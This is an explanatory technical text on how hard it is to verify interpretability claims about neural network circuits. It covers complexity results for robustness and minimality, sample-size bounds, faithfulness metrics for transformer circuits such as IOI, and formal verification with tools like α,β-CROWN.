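Some claims are hard to check even on a single input. A supplier may say that a network is redundant enough to give the same output whichever five of its units are removed, or that the units outside a circuit play no part in the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues formalise such claims as a problem called circuit robustness. An instance consists of a network, an input, a set H of units and a number k. The answer is "yes" if zero-ablating k or fewer units of H never changes the output.

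The loan network has a little of this redundancy. For an applicant with all three features, A and B are both 1 and the score is 1. Removing either unit lowers the score to 0, which still means approval, but removing both lowers it to −1, which means refusal. Anyone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters for this applicant.

Testing takes much longer as the sets get larger. If H has 100 units and k is 5, there are about 79 million sets to test, which takes about 22 hours at a thousand runs per second. If k is 10, there are about 19 trillion sets, which takes about 600 years at the same rate.

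Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete by studying the opposite question, whether removing some set of at most k units changes the output. They reduce CLIQUE to this question with a network much like the one for finding small circuits. Point units switch on line units and, for k = 3, the output is on only when at least three line units are on. Here, each point also has a suppressor, a unit with a strong negative weight that keeps the point's unit off. With all suppressors in place, the point and line units are off, so the output is 0.

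Removing a suppressor turns on the unit for its point, and no other removal turns anything on. Three removals can therefore turn on the units for at most three points, and the output changes only if three lines join those points. So the output stays the same under every removal of up to three units exactly when the graph has no triangle. The construction works the same way for larger k.

The problem remains hard for shallow networks with few inputs, since the proof uses a network with only three layers of inner units and a single input. A small k helps only in a limited sense. For k = 3, the number of sets grows roughly with the cube of the size of H, which is polynomial, but the exponent rises with k. Complexity theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if some method solves it in time that may grow very fast with k but grows polynomially with the size of the network, with an exponent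 that doesn't depend on k. Adolfi and colleagues show that no such method exists for the robustness problem, even when the depth and the number of inputs are fixed, unless a standard conjecture similar to P ≠ NP is false.

The single-input check is feasible when H is small. If H has 20 units, there are about a million subsets, and the auditor can test them all however large the rest of the network is. An auditor worried about one small region of a large network could therefore get an exact answer for that region.

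Adolfi and colleagues prove that checking robustness on every input is coNP-hard and place the problem in Π2p. The upper bound can be tightened to coNP. Robustness requires the output to stay the same for all inputs and all small subsets of H, so a single input and subset where the output changes is a complete counterexample, and two runs confirm it. The problem is therefore coNP-complete.

A small H no longer makes the check tractable if the claim covers all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues write in their discussion that it does, but in their table of results they leave this case open and list it as tractable only if the number of input units is also small. This case is hard, as the always-on unit u shows. Let H contain only u, and let k be 1. Removing u leaves the network's output unchanged on every input exactly when the formula is valid, so the check is coNP-hard even with a single unit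 in H.

### Units that every faithful circuit needs

A supplier may make the stronger claim that the network cannot produce the behaviour without a particular unit. The usual evidence is an ablation, which takes one run and shows that the output changes when the unit is removed and the rest of the network is left as it is. But some smaller circuit might still produce the original output without that unit. Adolfi and colleagues therefore define a necessary circuit as a set of units that shares at least one unit with every faithful circuit. They prove that finding a small one is NP-hard even for a single input.

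Checking that a given unit is necessary is hard too, even on one input. This can be derived from the problem MAX-CUT, which asks whether the points of a graph can be divided into two groups with at least m lines running between the groups. It is NP-complete. Build a network with these units:

- a unit for each point, which is on for the input in question
- two units for each line, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), where a and b are the units of its endpoints
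- a unit u that is always on
- an output unit, which is on if the line units' sum plus m times u is at least m

In the full network all the point units are on, so a − b is 0 for every line and u alone turns on the output. Removing u turns the output off, so u passes the ablation test. But a circuit can leave out some of the point units, and a line then contributes 1 if the circuit contains exactly one of its endpoints. If the points can be divided into two groups with at least m lines between them, a circuit can keep only the points in one group and turn on the output without u.

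For a triangle with m = 2, keeping one of the three points is enough, so u is not necessary. With m = 3, u is necessary because no division of a triangle cuts all three lines. In general, u is in every faithful circuit exactly when no division cuts m lines, so checking whether u is necessary is coNP-complete.

### Four kinds of minimality

Suppliers often say that a circuit is minimal. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four things this can mean, and explain them with the toy network mentioned earlier, whose output is the exclusive-or of six components and always equals the input x₂. Writing ⊕ for exclusive-or, the components are:

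- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0

v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, so only x₂ is left. A circuit is faithful here if the exclusive-or of its components equals x₂ for all four inputs.

| Kind of minimality | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component breaks the circuit when removed | All six components |
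| Locally minimal | Every component breaks the circuit when removed alone | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of one or more components breaks the circuit | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network has fewer components | v₁ |

All six components together are quasi-minimal because removing v₁ changes the output, but they are not locally minimal because v₆ is useless. The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ is locally minimal, but v₂ and v₃ are superfluous. Removing either one alone makes the circuit unfaithful, while removing both leaves v₁, which is faithful. The circuit of v₂ and v₄ has no superfluous components, but it is twice as large as the smallest circuit.

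The example also shows that the rest of the network can matter even when a circuit is faithful. The circuit v₁ works perfectly when all the other components are removed, but if only v₂ is removed, the network outputs x₁ ⊕ x₂ and is wrong on half of the inputs. A supplier who says that the components outside the circuit "don't matter" has to say whether all of them can be removed together or any of them can be removed.

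Once an auditor knows that the circuit is faithful, they can check the two weaker kinds of minimality with modest help from the supplier. For quasi-minimality, the supplier names one component and gives one input on which the circuit fails without it. For local minimality, the supplier gives such an input for each component, so a circuit of 40 units needs 40 inputs and 40 comparisons. This remains true when faithfulness covers every input, because one input is enough to show that removing a component breaks the circuit. The supplier has to find these inputs, which can be hard. In the network with the always-on unit, for example, finding an input on which removing u matters means finding an assignment that makes the formula false.

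To show that a sufficient subset of input features is subset-minimal, the auditor only needs to check that no single feature is superfluous, since then no group of features is superfluous either. This doesn't hold for circuits, because removing a second component can repair the damage done by removing the first. To confirm directly that a circuit of 40 units is subset-minimal, the auditor would need a failing input for each of the roughly 1.1 trillion ways of removing one or more units.

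The difficulty disappears if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, because local minimality then implies subset-minimality. If a circuit stayed faithful after a group of components was removed, it would also stay faithful with all but one of them put back, so that one could have been removed by itself. Hadad and colleagues study this condition under the name circuit monotonicity. The toy network violates it, because v₁ alone is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not.

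A circuit is cardinally minimal if no smaller circuit anywhere in the network is faithful, so examining only the circuit can't show that it is minimal. A network of 1,000 units has more than 10⁷⁰ sets of units smaller than a given circuit of 40. If faithfulness covers all inputs, cardinal minimality means that every smaller circuit fails on some input. Confirming that no circuit below a given size is faithful is the complement of the search problem that Adolfi and colleagues prove Σ2p-complete. It is therefore Π2p-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than checking that the supplied circuit is faithful.

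What a supplier can honestly claim depends on how the circuit was found. Hadad and colleagues compare three methods by the number of times they have to check whether some candidate circuit is faithful:

1. For a quasi-minimal circuit, the supplier can use a binary search that Adolfi and colleagues devised. It lines up circuits from the whole network down to nothing, each with one component fewer than the last. The first is faithful and the last is not. The method checks the circuit in the middle, keeps the half whose two ends still differ, and repeats this until a faithful circuit stands next to an unfaithful one. The component that separates them is the breaking point. With 1,000 components this takes about 10 checks.
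2. A greedy method goes through the components once and removes each one whose absence leaves the circuit faithful. That takes 1,000 checks, and Hadad and colleagues guarantee only that it passes through a quasi-minimal circuit on the way.
3. An exhaustive version repeats the greedy pass until it can remove nothing more. It ends with a locally minimal circuit and may need about half a million checks.

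If faithfulness is checked only on a list of inputs, each check just requires running the circuit, and all three methods are practical for small networks. If the circuit must be faithful on every input, each check is a coNP-complete problem, so it matters a lot whether a method needs 10 checks or half a million.

In the toy network, the greedy and exhaustive methods both end with v₁ to v₅, whatever order they use, although v₁ alone would have been enough. They can remove only v₆, because removing any other single component breaks the circuit. Adolfi and colleagues think something similar happens in practice. They argue that common discovery programs, which remove components one at a time if the effect is small, are suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that this helps explain why the circuits they return often contain unnecessary units.

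A supplier might also say that a circuit is the only faithful one of its size, and so the only candidate for an explanation. To confirm this, the auditor must rule out every other circuit of that size. Adolfi and colleagues show that counting the faithful circuits of a given size is #P-complete for a single input and #P-hard for all inputs.

### The claims and their complexity

The table covers multilayer perceptrons with yes-or-no inputs. "Theorem" marks results that Adolfi and colleagues prove, and "derived" marks consequences of the arguments above.

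| Claim | Form | Complexity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| This circuit matches the network on one input or a list | A fixed number of comparisons | P | Immediate |
| This circuit matches the network on every input, under zero ablation or patching | For all inputs | coNP-complete | Derived |
| This circuit keeps its output on the reference inputs for all activations the other units can take | For all inputs that supply the activations | coNP-complete | Derived |
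| Copying these units' activations from one input gives that input's output everywhere | For all inputs | coNP-complete | Derived |
| Some circuit of at most k units matches the network on one input | There is a circuit | NP-complete | Theorem |
| Some circuit of at most k units matches the network on every input | There is a circuit such that for all inputs | Σ2p-complete | Theorem |
| Removing up to k units of H never changes the output on one input | For all subsets | coNP-complete | Theorem |
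| Removing up to k units of H never changes the output on any input | For all inputs and subsets | coNP-complete | Hardness and membership in Π2p: theorem; membership in coNP: derived |
| This unit is in every circuit that is faithful on one input | For all circuits | coNP-complete | Derived |
| Removing this unit breaks the circuit on some input | There is an input | NP-complete | Derived |
| Removing any part of this circuit breaks it on some input | For all parts there is an input | In Π2p | Derived |
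| No circuit of fewer than k units matches the network on every input | For all smaller circuits there is an input | Π2p-complete | Derived from the Σ2p theorem |

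## What does testing on samples establish?

Most of the claims in the table allow no exceptions. A supplier could make a weaker claim, for example that an applicant's income determines the decision in at least 95% of completions, or that a circuit matches the network on at least 99% of inputs. An auditor who can accept a small error in the percentage can check such claims quickly by random sampling. Deciding exactly whether the true percentage is at least 95% is at least as hard as checking a claim that allows no exceptions.

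### Features that settle most completions

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, replace sufficient subsets with δ-relevant sets. Take an input x and a set S of its features. Keep the features in S at their values in x, and draw every other feature at random, with 0 and 1 equally likely. If Φ is the function that the network computes and y is the resulting random completion, S is δ-relevant when

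P(Φ(y) = Φ(x) | y_S = x_S) ≥ δ.

With δ = 1, this is the definition of a sufficient subset. For smaller δ, some completions may change the output.

Suppose an applicant to the loan network has an income and savings but no guarantor. With only income fixed, three of the four completions lead to approval, so income is 0.75-relevant. If we also fix the absence of a guarantor, only one of the two remaining completions leads to approval, and the probability drops to 0.5. Adding a feature to a δ-relevant set can therefore stop it from being δ-relevant, which never happens with a sufficient subset. The supplier also can no longer prove that no feature is superfluous by giving one counterexample for each, because a claim of δ-relevance allows exceptions.

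Deciding exactly whether the probability reaches δ is a counting problem. The network for "(p and q) or (not p and r) or (not r)" outputs 1 in seven of its eight rows, so for the input with all three variables at 0, the empty set is δ-relevant for every δ up to 0.875. For a larger formula, the auditor has to know what share of assignments make it true. Wäldchen and colleagues note that checking a given set is PP-hard when δ is below 1 and in coNP when δ = 1. PP contains coNP, so the weaker claim, with δ below 1, is at least as hard to check exactly. The difficulty comes from borderline cases, since with 60 free features and δ = 0.5, a set can pass or fail by one completion out of 2⁶⁰.

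Few auditors would care about one completion in 2⁶⁰. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore consider sets for which the probability is known to be either at least δ or below δ − γ, where γ is a gap that the auditor chooses. A sampling method then decides which it is:

1. Draw n random completions, where n is 2 ln 3 / γ², rounded up.
2. Run the network on each and compute the share that keep the original output.
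3. Accept the set if the share is at least δ − γ/2, and reject it otherwise.

For δ = 0.95 and γ = 0.1, this takes 220 completions, and the auditor accepts if at least 90% of them keep the output. The answer is wrong with probability at most one third. By the same formula, 600 completions lower this bound to 5%. If the true probability is inside the gap, here between 0.85 and 0.95, the method may give either answer.

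The number of completions depends only on the gap and the confidence the auditor wants. It is the same for 30 free features as for a million. The method only runs the network, so it works equally well for comparing a circuit with the network on random inputs.

Tolerating exceptions is what makes the check easy. Tolerating a less exact output does not have this effect, as Wurm's construction showed.

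The supplier's search for a small set of features stays hard even with the gap. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and α is any constant above 0. Returning all d features already achieves a factor of d.

### Relative and additive error

A theorem by Barceló and colleagues seems to contradict the success of sampling. They study the problem of counting the completions that a model approves. For perceptrons, exact counting is #P-complete, but a polynomial-time method can approximate the count. For multilayer perceptrons, they show that no fast randomised method can do even that unless NP = RP. (RP is the class of problems that a fast randomised method can solve while never giving a false "yes".)

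The two results use different measures of error. Sampling estimates a share with a small additive error, such as 0.01. Barceló and colleagues require a small relative error, meaning the estimate must be within, say, 10% of the true count. Suppose a network approves exactly one of 2⁶⁰ completions. Estimating the share as zero gives an additive error of less than a billionth of a billionth, but a relative error of 100%. A method with a relative error of at most 10% must return 0 when the count is 0 and a positive number when the count is 1, so it would solve SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula has any satisfying assignment.

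For an auditor who wants to know how often an explanation fails, a bound on additive error is usually enough. But if failures are dangerous, the difference between no failures and very few matters, and the auditor needs a bound on relative error. Sampling can provide one only when failures are common enough to appear in the sample, because estimating a small failure rate p to within 10% of its value takes a number of samples proportional to 1/p.

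Perceptrons are easier because each feature adds a fixed amount to the score. Counting approvals then amounts to counting the ways of packing items into a bag with a weight limit, a problem with known approximation methods. If the weights are small whole numbers, even the exact count is easy. Take the lender who approves when 3 × income + 2 × savings + guarantor − 2 × debts − 3 is at least 0, and fix income at 1. The auditor can go through the other features one at a time and record how many combinations produce each score:

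| Score | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Six of the eight completions score 0 or more, so income is 0.75-relevant for this lender too. Each added feature doubles the number of completions, while the table grows with the range of possible scores.

### How many samples are enough

Hoeffding's inequality, which Wäldchen and colleagues also use, bounds the probability that a share measured on a sample differs from the true share by a given amount. For n independent tests, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 5% gives n = ln 40 / (2ε²), or 18,445 tests for ε = 0.01.

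If an explanation passes all N independent tests, we can use a better bound and conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/N. This is because an explanation with failure rate p passes all N tests with probability (1 − p)^N, which is below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N.

| What the auditor wants to show with 95% confidence | Independent tests |
|---|---|
| The failure rate to within 0.05 | 738 |
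| The failure rate to within 0.01 | 18,445 |
| The failure rate to within 0.001 | 1,844,440 |
| A failure rate below 1%, given no failures | 299 |
| A failure rate below 0.1%, given no failures | 2,995 |
| A failure rate below one in a million, given no failures | about 3 million |

A circuit that passes on 10,000 randomly drawn loan applications may still fail on 0.03% of all applications. For a lender with a million applicants a year, that is up to 300 people. Lowering that limit to one person would take three million tests and 300 times as much computation, which is easy for a network with a million weights but can be difficult for a large language model.

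These bounds hold only if the supplier settled on the explanation before anyone drew the test inputs. Suppose a supplier tries 1,000 circuits on the same inputs and offers one that passes. Any of the 1,000 could be bad and still pass by luck, so the bound on the failure rate rises from 3/N to about 9.9/N. If the supplier could have picked any subset of 1,000 units, the bound rises to about 696/N, which is 7% for 10,000 inputs. The auditor can restore the 3/N bound by drawing new inputs after receiving the circuit.

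### What a sample can miss

Suppose a formula with 60 variables is false under exactly one assignment. If we build the network with the always-on unit from this formula, the supplier's circuit disagrees with the network on one input out of 2⁶⁰. A million random tests would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding that input, so the auditor would almost certainly see a million agreements, just as with a circuit that never fails. Sampling cannot distinguish these two circuits, and the hardness proofs depend on such cases. Outside the proofs, Hadad and colleagues also report circuits that pass on samples but fail an exact check.

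A failure rate also depends on the distribution of inputs. Under zero ablation, the circuit made of unit A fails only for applicants with an income and a guarantor but no savings. The failure rate is 12.5% if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. If only one applicant in 10,000 is of that kind, the rate is 0.01%, and a test on 1,000 applicants will probably find no failures. If the bank later advertises to young people whose parents can act as guarantors, the failure rate goes up even though the network and the circuit haven't changed, and the earlier test gives no bound on the new rate.

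### Faithfulness scores for language models

Researchers looking for circuits in language models rely almost entirely on samples, since nobody can run a model on every possible text. These models are transformers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron. A circuit usually consists of some of these heads and perceptrons, or of some of the connections (edges) between them.

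In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a demanding test called causal scrubbing. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes a key part of the method as separating every path from the model's input to its output, so that the tester can replace activations on one path without disturbing the others. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model on which much of this research was done, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. In each layer, a path can pass through one head or none, and then through the perceptron or around it, which gives 26 options per layer and about 95 quadrillion paths in total.

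Most researchers therefore use simpler tests. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. To see how much this matters, they retested the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had published in 2023. It is supposed to perform indirect object identification (IOI), completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The score in the retest compares how strongly the model's output favors "Mary" over "John" when the model runs normally and when only the circuit is intact. A score of 100% means the output favors "Mary" equally strongly in both cases. A score below 0% means the circuit's output favors "John".

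Wang and colleagues reported 87%. They had replaced the activations of heads outside the circuit with averages over sentences that contain three different names. Miller and colleagues changed one detail at a time:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of averages | Lower |
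| Ablate at all positions in the text, including those where the circuit is said to work | Lower |
| Average over more sentences | Higher |
| Test only sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence and then average | Much higher |

Some combinations scored below 0%. Miller and colleagues are worried that the version with edges and specific positions scores so far above 100%, because it best matches the original description of the circuit.

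The last row of the table concerns the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one in one sentence and 0.1 points above it in another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 0.5 points. If we average the margins before dividing, the circuit recovers 85% of the full model's margin. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 500%, which average about 288%.

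An average can also hide failures, because scores that are too high can offset scores that are too low. The IOI circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on average but not for many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found that scores for single sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

A larger sample would not settle which ablation is right, because each ablation tests a different claim. Miller and colleagues show this with tiny transformers compiled from known algorithms by a program called Tracr, so the correct circuit is known. In one of them, an edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under patching with activations from another input,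 which preserves it. Three automated search methods had seemed to make mistakes on these models, but all three found the correct circuit when Miller and colleagues judged them by the ablation used in the search.

### Statistical tests of circuits

A score of 87% is hard to interpret without something to compare it to. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised tests that give a verdict. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

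- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model do better than each other about equally often, with each winning on 40% to 60% of the inputs.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit does clearly more damage than removing an edge from a random path that the testers added to the circuit.

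They applied these to two Tracr circuits and to four circuits that other researchers had found in trained transformers. Those four were the IOI circuit and circuits for continuing a repeated sequence (induction), predicting variable names in a program's documentation (docstring), and completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year (greater-than).

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
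|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half the edges in the greater-than circuit without making either circuit less faithful.

The paper also used an easier test that compares a circuit with 100 random ones. To pass, the circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them, which is enough to conclude, at the 5% significance level, that it is more faithful than a random circuit at least 90% of the time. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the full model's edges. So they are far from arbitrary, although they failed all three ideal tests.

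Removing a circuit and measuring the damage turned out to be a poor test. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with ones from altered sentences, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the IOI or the greater-than circuit. This did not happen with zero ablation.

An auditor should be careful with a pass on the equivalence or independence test, because a circuit passes unless the data provide strong evidence against it, so a small sample makes passing easier. With ten inputs, a circuit that outperforms the model only 20% of the time would pass the equivalence test more often than not. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a bad circuit. The bound of 3/N does not have this problem, because a supplier who runs fewer tests gets a weaker guarantee. Equivalence is also a loose requirement, since a circuit that does slightly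 better than the model on half of the inputs and far worse on the other half would pass.

### Circuits that change with the inputs

More recent work suggests that even a narrow task may have more than one circuit. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied how Gemma-2-2b, a two-billion-parameter language model, adds two numbers. He divided the task into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. For each subtask, he ablated each of the model's more than 79,000 edges separately and ranked the edges by the change in performance. He then compared the rankings by their correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

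When he grouped subtasks whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, he got about five clusters. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different cluster from those with a longer second number. The model's accuracy also differed between a subtask and its mirror image, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed one cluster, so they share some of the important edges.

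A supplier who finds a circuit on problems such as 47 + 85 therefore has little basis for claiming it explains addition in general. The sample-size bounds don't help, because even a sample of 3 million two-digit problems includes no problems of other lengths. Sun's rankings are indirect evidence, though. They come from removing single edges, which can miss components that compensate for each other. A different ranking also does not prove that the circuit from one subtask would fail on another, because two different circuits can both be faithful on the same inputs.

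### Several circuits that pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases systematically. They trained multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions, keeping them small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. More than one always met the usual criteria. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms fitted, and the same algorithm fitted different parts of the network. This ambiguity doesn't come from testing too few inputs or overlooking a candidate, and a larger sample can't resolve it because it can only eliminate circuits that fail on some input.

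Feature-based explanations have the same problem once they allow exceptions. Bassan and colleagues prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that a function of n features can have on the order of 2ⁿ/√n minimal sets, meaning sets that reach a required average agreement over all inputs and from which nothing can be removed. In a majority vote among 20 features, for example, the features are interchangeable, so if one set of ten just reaches the required level, all 184,756 sets of ten do. If no exceptions are allowed, a function has exactly one minimal set.

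Auditors can sometimes narrow the choice between faithful circuits by removing components from the full network. In the toy network of six components, v₁ alone is a faithful circuit and so is the pair v₂ and v₄, so comparing outputs cannot favour either one. Suppose one supplier claims that the full network produces its output using only v₂ and v₄, and another claims that it uses only v₁. The first claim implies that removing v₁ should make no difference, and the second implies the same about v₂. Removing either component makes the full network wrong on half of the inputs, so both claims are false.

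## How far do exact verification programs reach?

Sampling cannot distinguish a circuit that never fails from one that fails on a single input out of 2⁶⁰, but a verification program sometimes can. The user gives the program a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and the program tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region. It then reports that the condition holds, gives a counterexample, or runs out of time.

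### Bounding and splitting

The loan network is small enough that we can work through the method by hand. Let income, savings and guarantor each take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose a supplier claims that unit A and the output unit form a faithful circuit for applicants without a guarantor, under zero ablation and within a tolerance of 0.1. The network's score is A + B − 1. The circuit's score is A′ − 1, where A′ is the circuit's own copy of A. The program has to prove that the difference, A + B − A′, stays between −0.1 and 0.1.

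1. It starts with a range for each unit. Without a guarantor, the sum inside B is income − 1, which is never above 0, so B is always 0. The sum inside A, which we can call s, is income + savings − 1 and lies between −1 and 1. A and A′ therefore both lie between 0 and 1, and the difference between −1 and 1. This range is too wide because the calculation ignores that A and A′ are always equal.
2. It then bounds each unit by straight lines. For s between −1 and 1, ReLU(s) is never above (s + 1)/2 and never below s/2. The difference is therefore at most (s + 1)/2 − s/2 = 0.5, and by the same argument at least −0.5. This is better, but still not within 0.1.
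3. It splits the problem into two cases. If s is 0 or more, A and A′ both equal s. If s is negative, both are 0. The difference is 0 in either case, which proves the claim.

If the region also included applicants with a guarantor, the claim would be false, and the program could return the applicant with an income, a guarantor and no savings. Many programs look for such a counterexample before they attempt a proof.

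Splitting takes the most computation, because each further unit can double the number of cases. When a network has few inputs, a program can split the input region instead and bound each part separately. α,β-CROWN, the most successful program at present, won the contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It adjusts the slopes of lines like s/2 to get the tightest bounds, uses the condition that defines each case to tighten them further, and runs these calculations on graphics processors.

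Even with better bounds, exact verification remains hard in the worst case. As Hadad and colleagues note, Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that it is NP-hard for networks with piecewise linear units such as ReLU. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that it is NP-hard even for networks with just one layer and simple conditions on inputs and outputs. Their NP-complete problem is to decide whether some permitted input leads to a specified kind of output, which amounts to deciding whether a counterexample exists. Proving that there is no counterexample is therefore coNP-complete. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends membership in NP to all piecewise linear activation functions and proves a polynomial bound that was missing from an earlier argument.

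### Checking a circuit with a paired network

A verification program normally takes one network, but a claim about a circuit compares two. Hadad and colleagues therefore combine the circuit and the full network into a single network, which they call a siamese encoding. They give both parts the same input and fix the components missing from the circuit at the chosen values. The combined network outputs both sets of scores, and the program has to prove that they differ by at most the tolerance. If it does, the circuit is input-robust. The calculation with A and A′ was a small example of this comparison.

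Checking patching robustness requires connecting the copies of the network differently. The circuit runs on a fixed input x, while the full network runs on a second input z, which can be any input in a given region. Each component outside the circuit is set to its activation in the full network on z. The program has to prove that, for every such z, the circuit's output stays close to the full network's output on x. To test both kinds of robustness at once, Hadad and colleagues combine three copies of the network.

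VNN-LIB, the standard file format for verification problems, only recently began to support such comparisons. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, can express properties that involve several networks or several uses of the same one. Before that, users had to build a single combined network themselves.

Hadad and colleagues use these checks in their greedy search, which now removes a component only if the program proves that the rest is still faithful. If faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components never breaks a faithful circuit, a component that the search couldn't remove from a larger circuit can't be removed from a smaller one either. A single pass then leaves no group of components that could still be removed.

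Faithfulness under zero ablation isn't always monotonic, as in the toy network of six components. Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic when the circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, provided that the patching region contains the input region and that any mixture of activations from different inputs also occurs on some single input. Adding a component to the circuit then replaces its patched value with its value on the actual input. The patching test already covered that value, so the addition can't produce a new output.

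The condition about mixtures is demanding. In the toy network, v₂ and v₃ always have the same value, so no input produces a mixture in which they differ. The circuit v₁ is faithful even when the other five components take their values from another input, because those values cancel. If we add v₂ to the circuit, v₂ takes its value from the actual input while v₃ takes its value from the other one, and the output can be wrong. Hadad and colleagues choose regions that meet the first condition in their experiment with both kinds of robustness, but they do not report testing the second on their trained network.

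### What the certified circuits show

Hadad and colleagues tried the method on four small image networks, one each for photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and steering a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were single neurons for MNIST and filters for the others. A filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern at different positions in the image. For each circuit, they took three images and allowed every pixel value to change by up to ε, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.015 depending on the network.

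They compared two versions of the greedy search, both with zero ablation. The first version removed a component if the circuit still matched the network on the three images. The second removed a component only if α,β-CROWN proved that the circuit still matched the network on the whole region. They then checked how many of the circuits from the first version were robust on the region.

| Network | Components | Sampled circuits that are robust | Size: sampled, certified | Search time: sampled, certified |
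|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 46.5% | 16.5, 19.2 | 0.23 s, 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 19.2% | 12.6, 15.8 | 0.31 s, 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 27.6% | 28.9, 29.6 | 0.11 s, 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 9.5% | 5.8, 6.8 | 0.01 s, 180 s |

The certified circuits were guaranteed to be robust in 100% of cases, because the search never removes a component without a proof. It is more informative that they are only slightly larger than the others. Sampling produced low percentages of robust circuits, but it tested three images and none of the altered versions that make up the region, so the experiment doesn't show how a search that tested thousands of alterations would have done.

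The times are for a whole search, which queries the program once per component. On CIFAR-10, each query takes about 41 seconds on average. An auditor who receives a finished circuit needs only one query, so the check takes closer to a minute than to the 50 minutes of the search. Hadad and colleagues stopped each query after 45 seconds of splitting. If a query in the search times out, the component has to stay because there is no proof that it can be removed, so some certified circuits may be larger than necessary. When the same program checked the finished sampled circuits, between 1% and 5% of the queries timed out.

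Certification gets less useful as the region grows. On MNIST, raising ε from 0.005 to 0.05 lowered the share of sampled circuits that were robust from 46% to 0, while the average certified circuit grew from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. On TaxiNet with ε = 0.01, the average certified circuit contained 7.9 of the 8 filters, so it explained very little even though it was certainly faithful.

The failure rate also depends on what has to match. The main image classification experiments compare the score for the correct class. On MNIST, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust when Hadad and colleagues required the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, but only 6% were when they limited the change in every class's score.

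For patching robustness, they compared certified circuits with circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their averages.

| Network | Robust, found with zeros | Robust, found with averages | Certified size | Certified search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.6 of 72 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 of 34 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 34.3 of 48 | 2,907 s |
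| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 of 8 | 176 s |

These percentages leave out cases in which a check timed out. On CIFAR-10, 31% of cases timed out, even with a two-minute limit. The true figure for circuits found with zeros could be between 32% and 63%, depending on how those cases would have turned out.

On MNIST, the certified circuits are smaller than those found with zeros (about 20 neurons) or averages (about 19). This may be because the patching test is easy to pass when its region is small. The patched activations then come from images almost identical to x, so the components outside the circuit still carry much of their normal signal. In one run of the experiment that required both kinds of robustness, the search removed every component and the empty circuit passed. An auditor therefore needs to know the size of the patching region to judge a claim that a circuit is "provably patching-robust".

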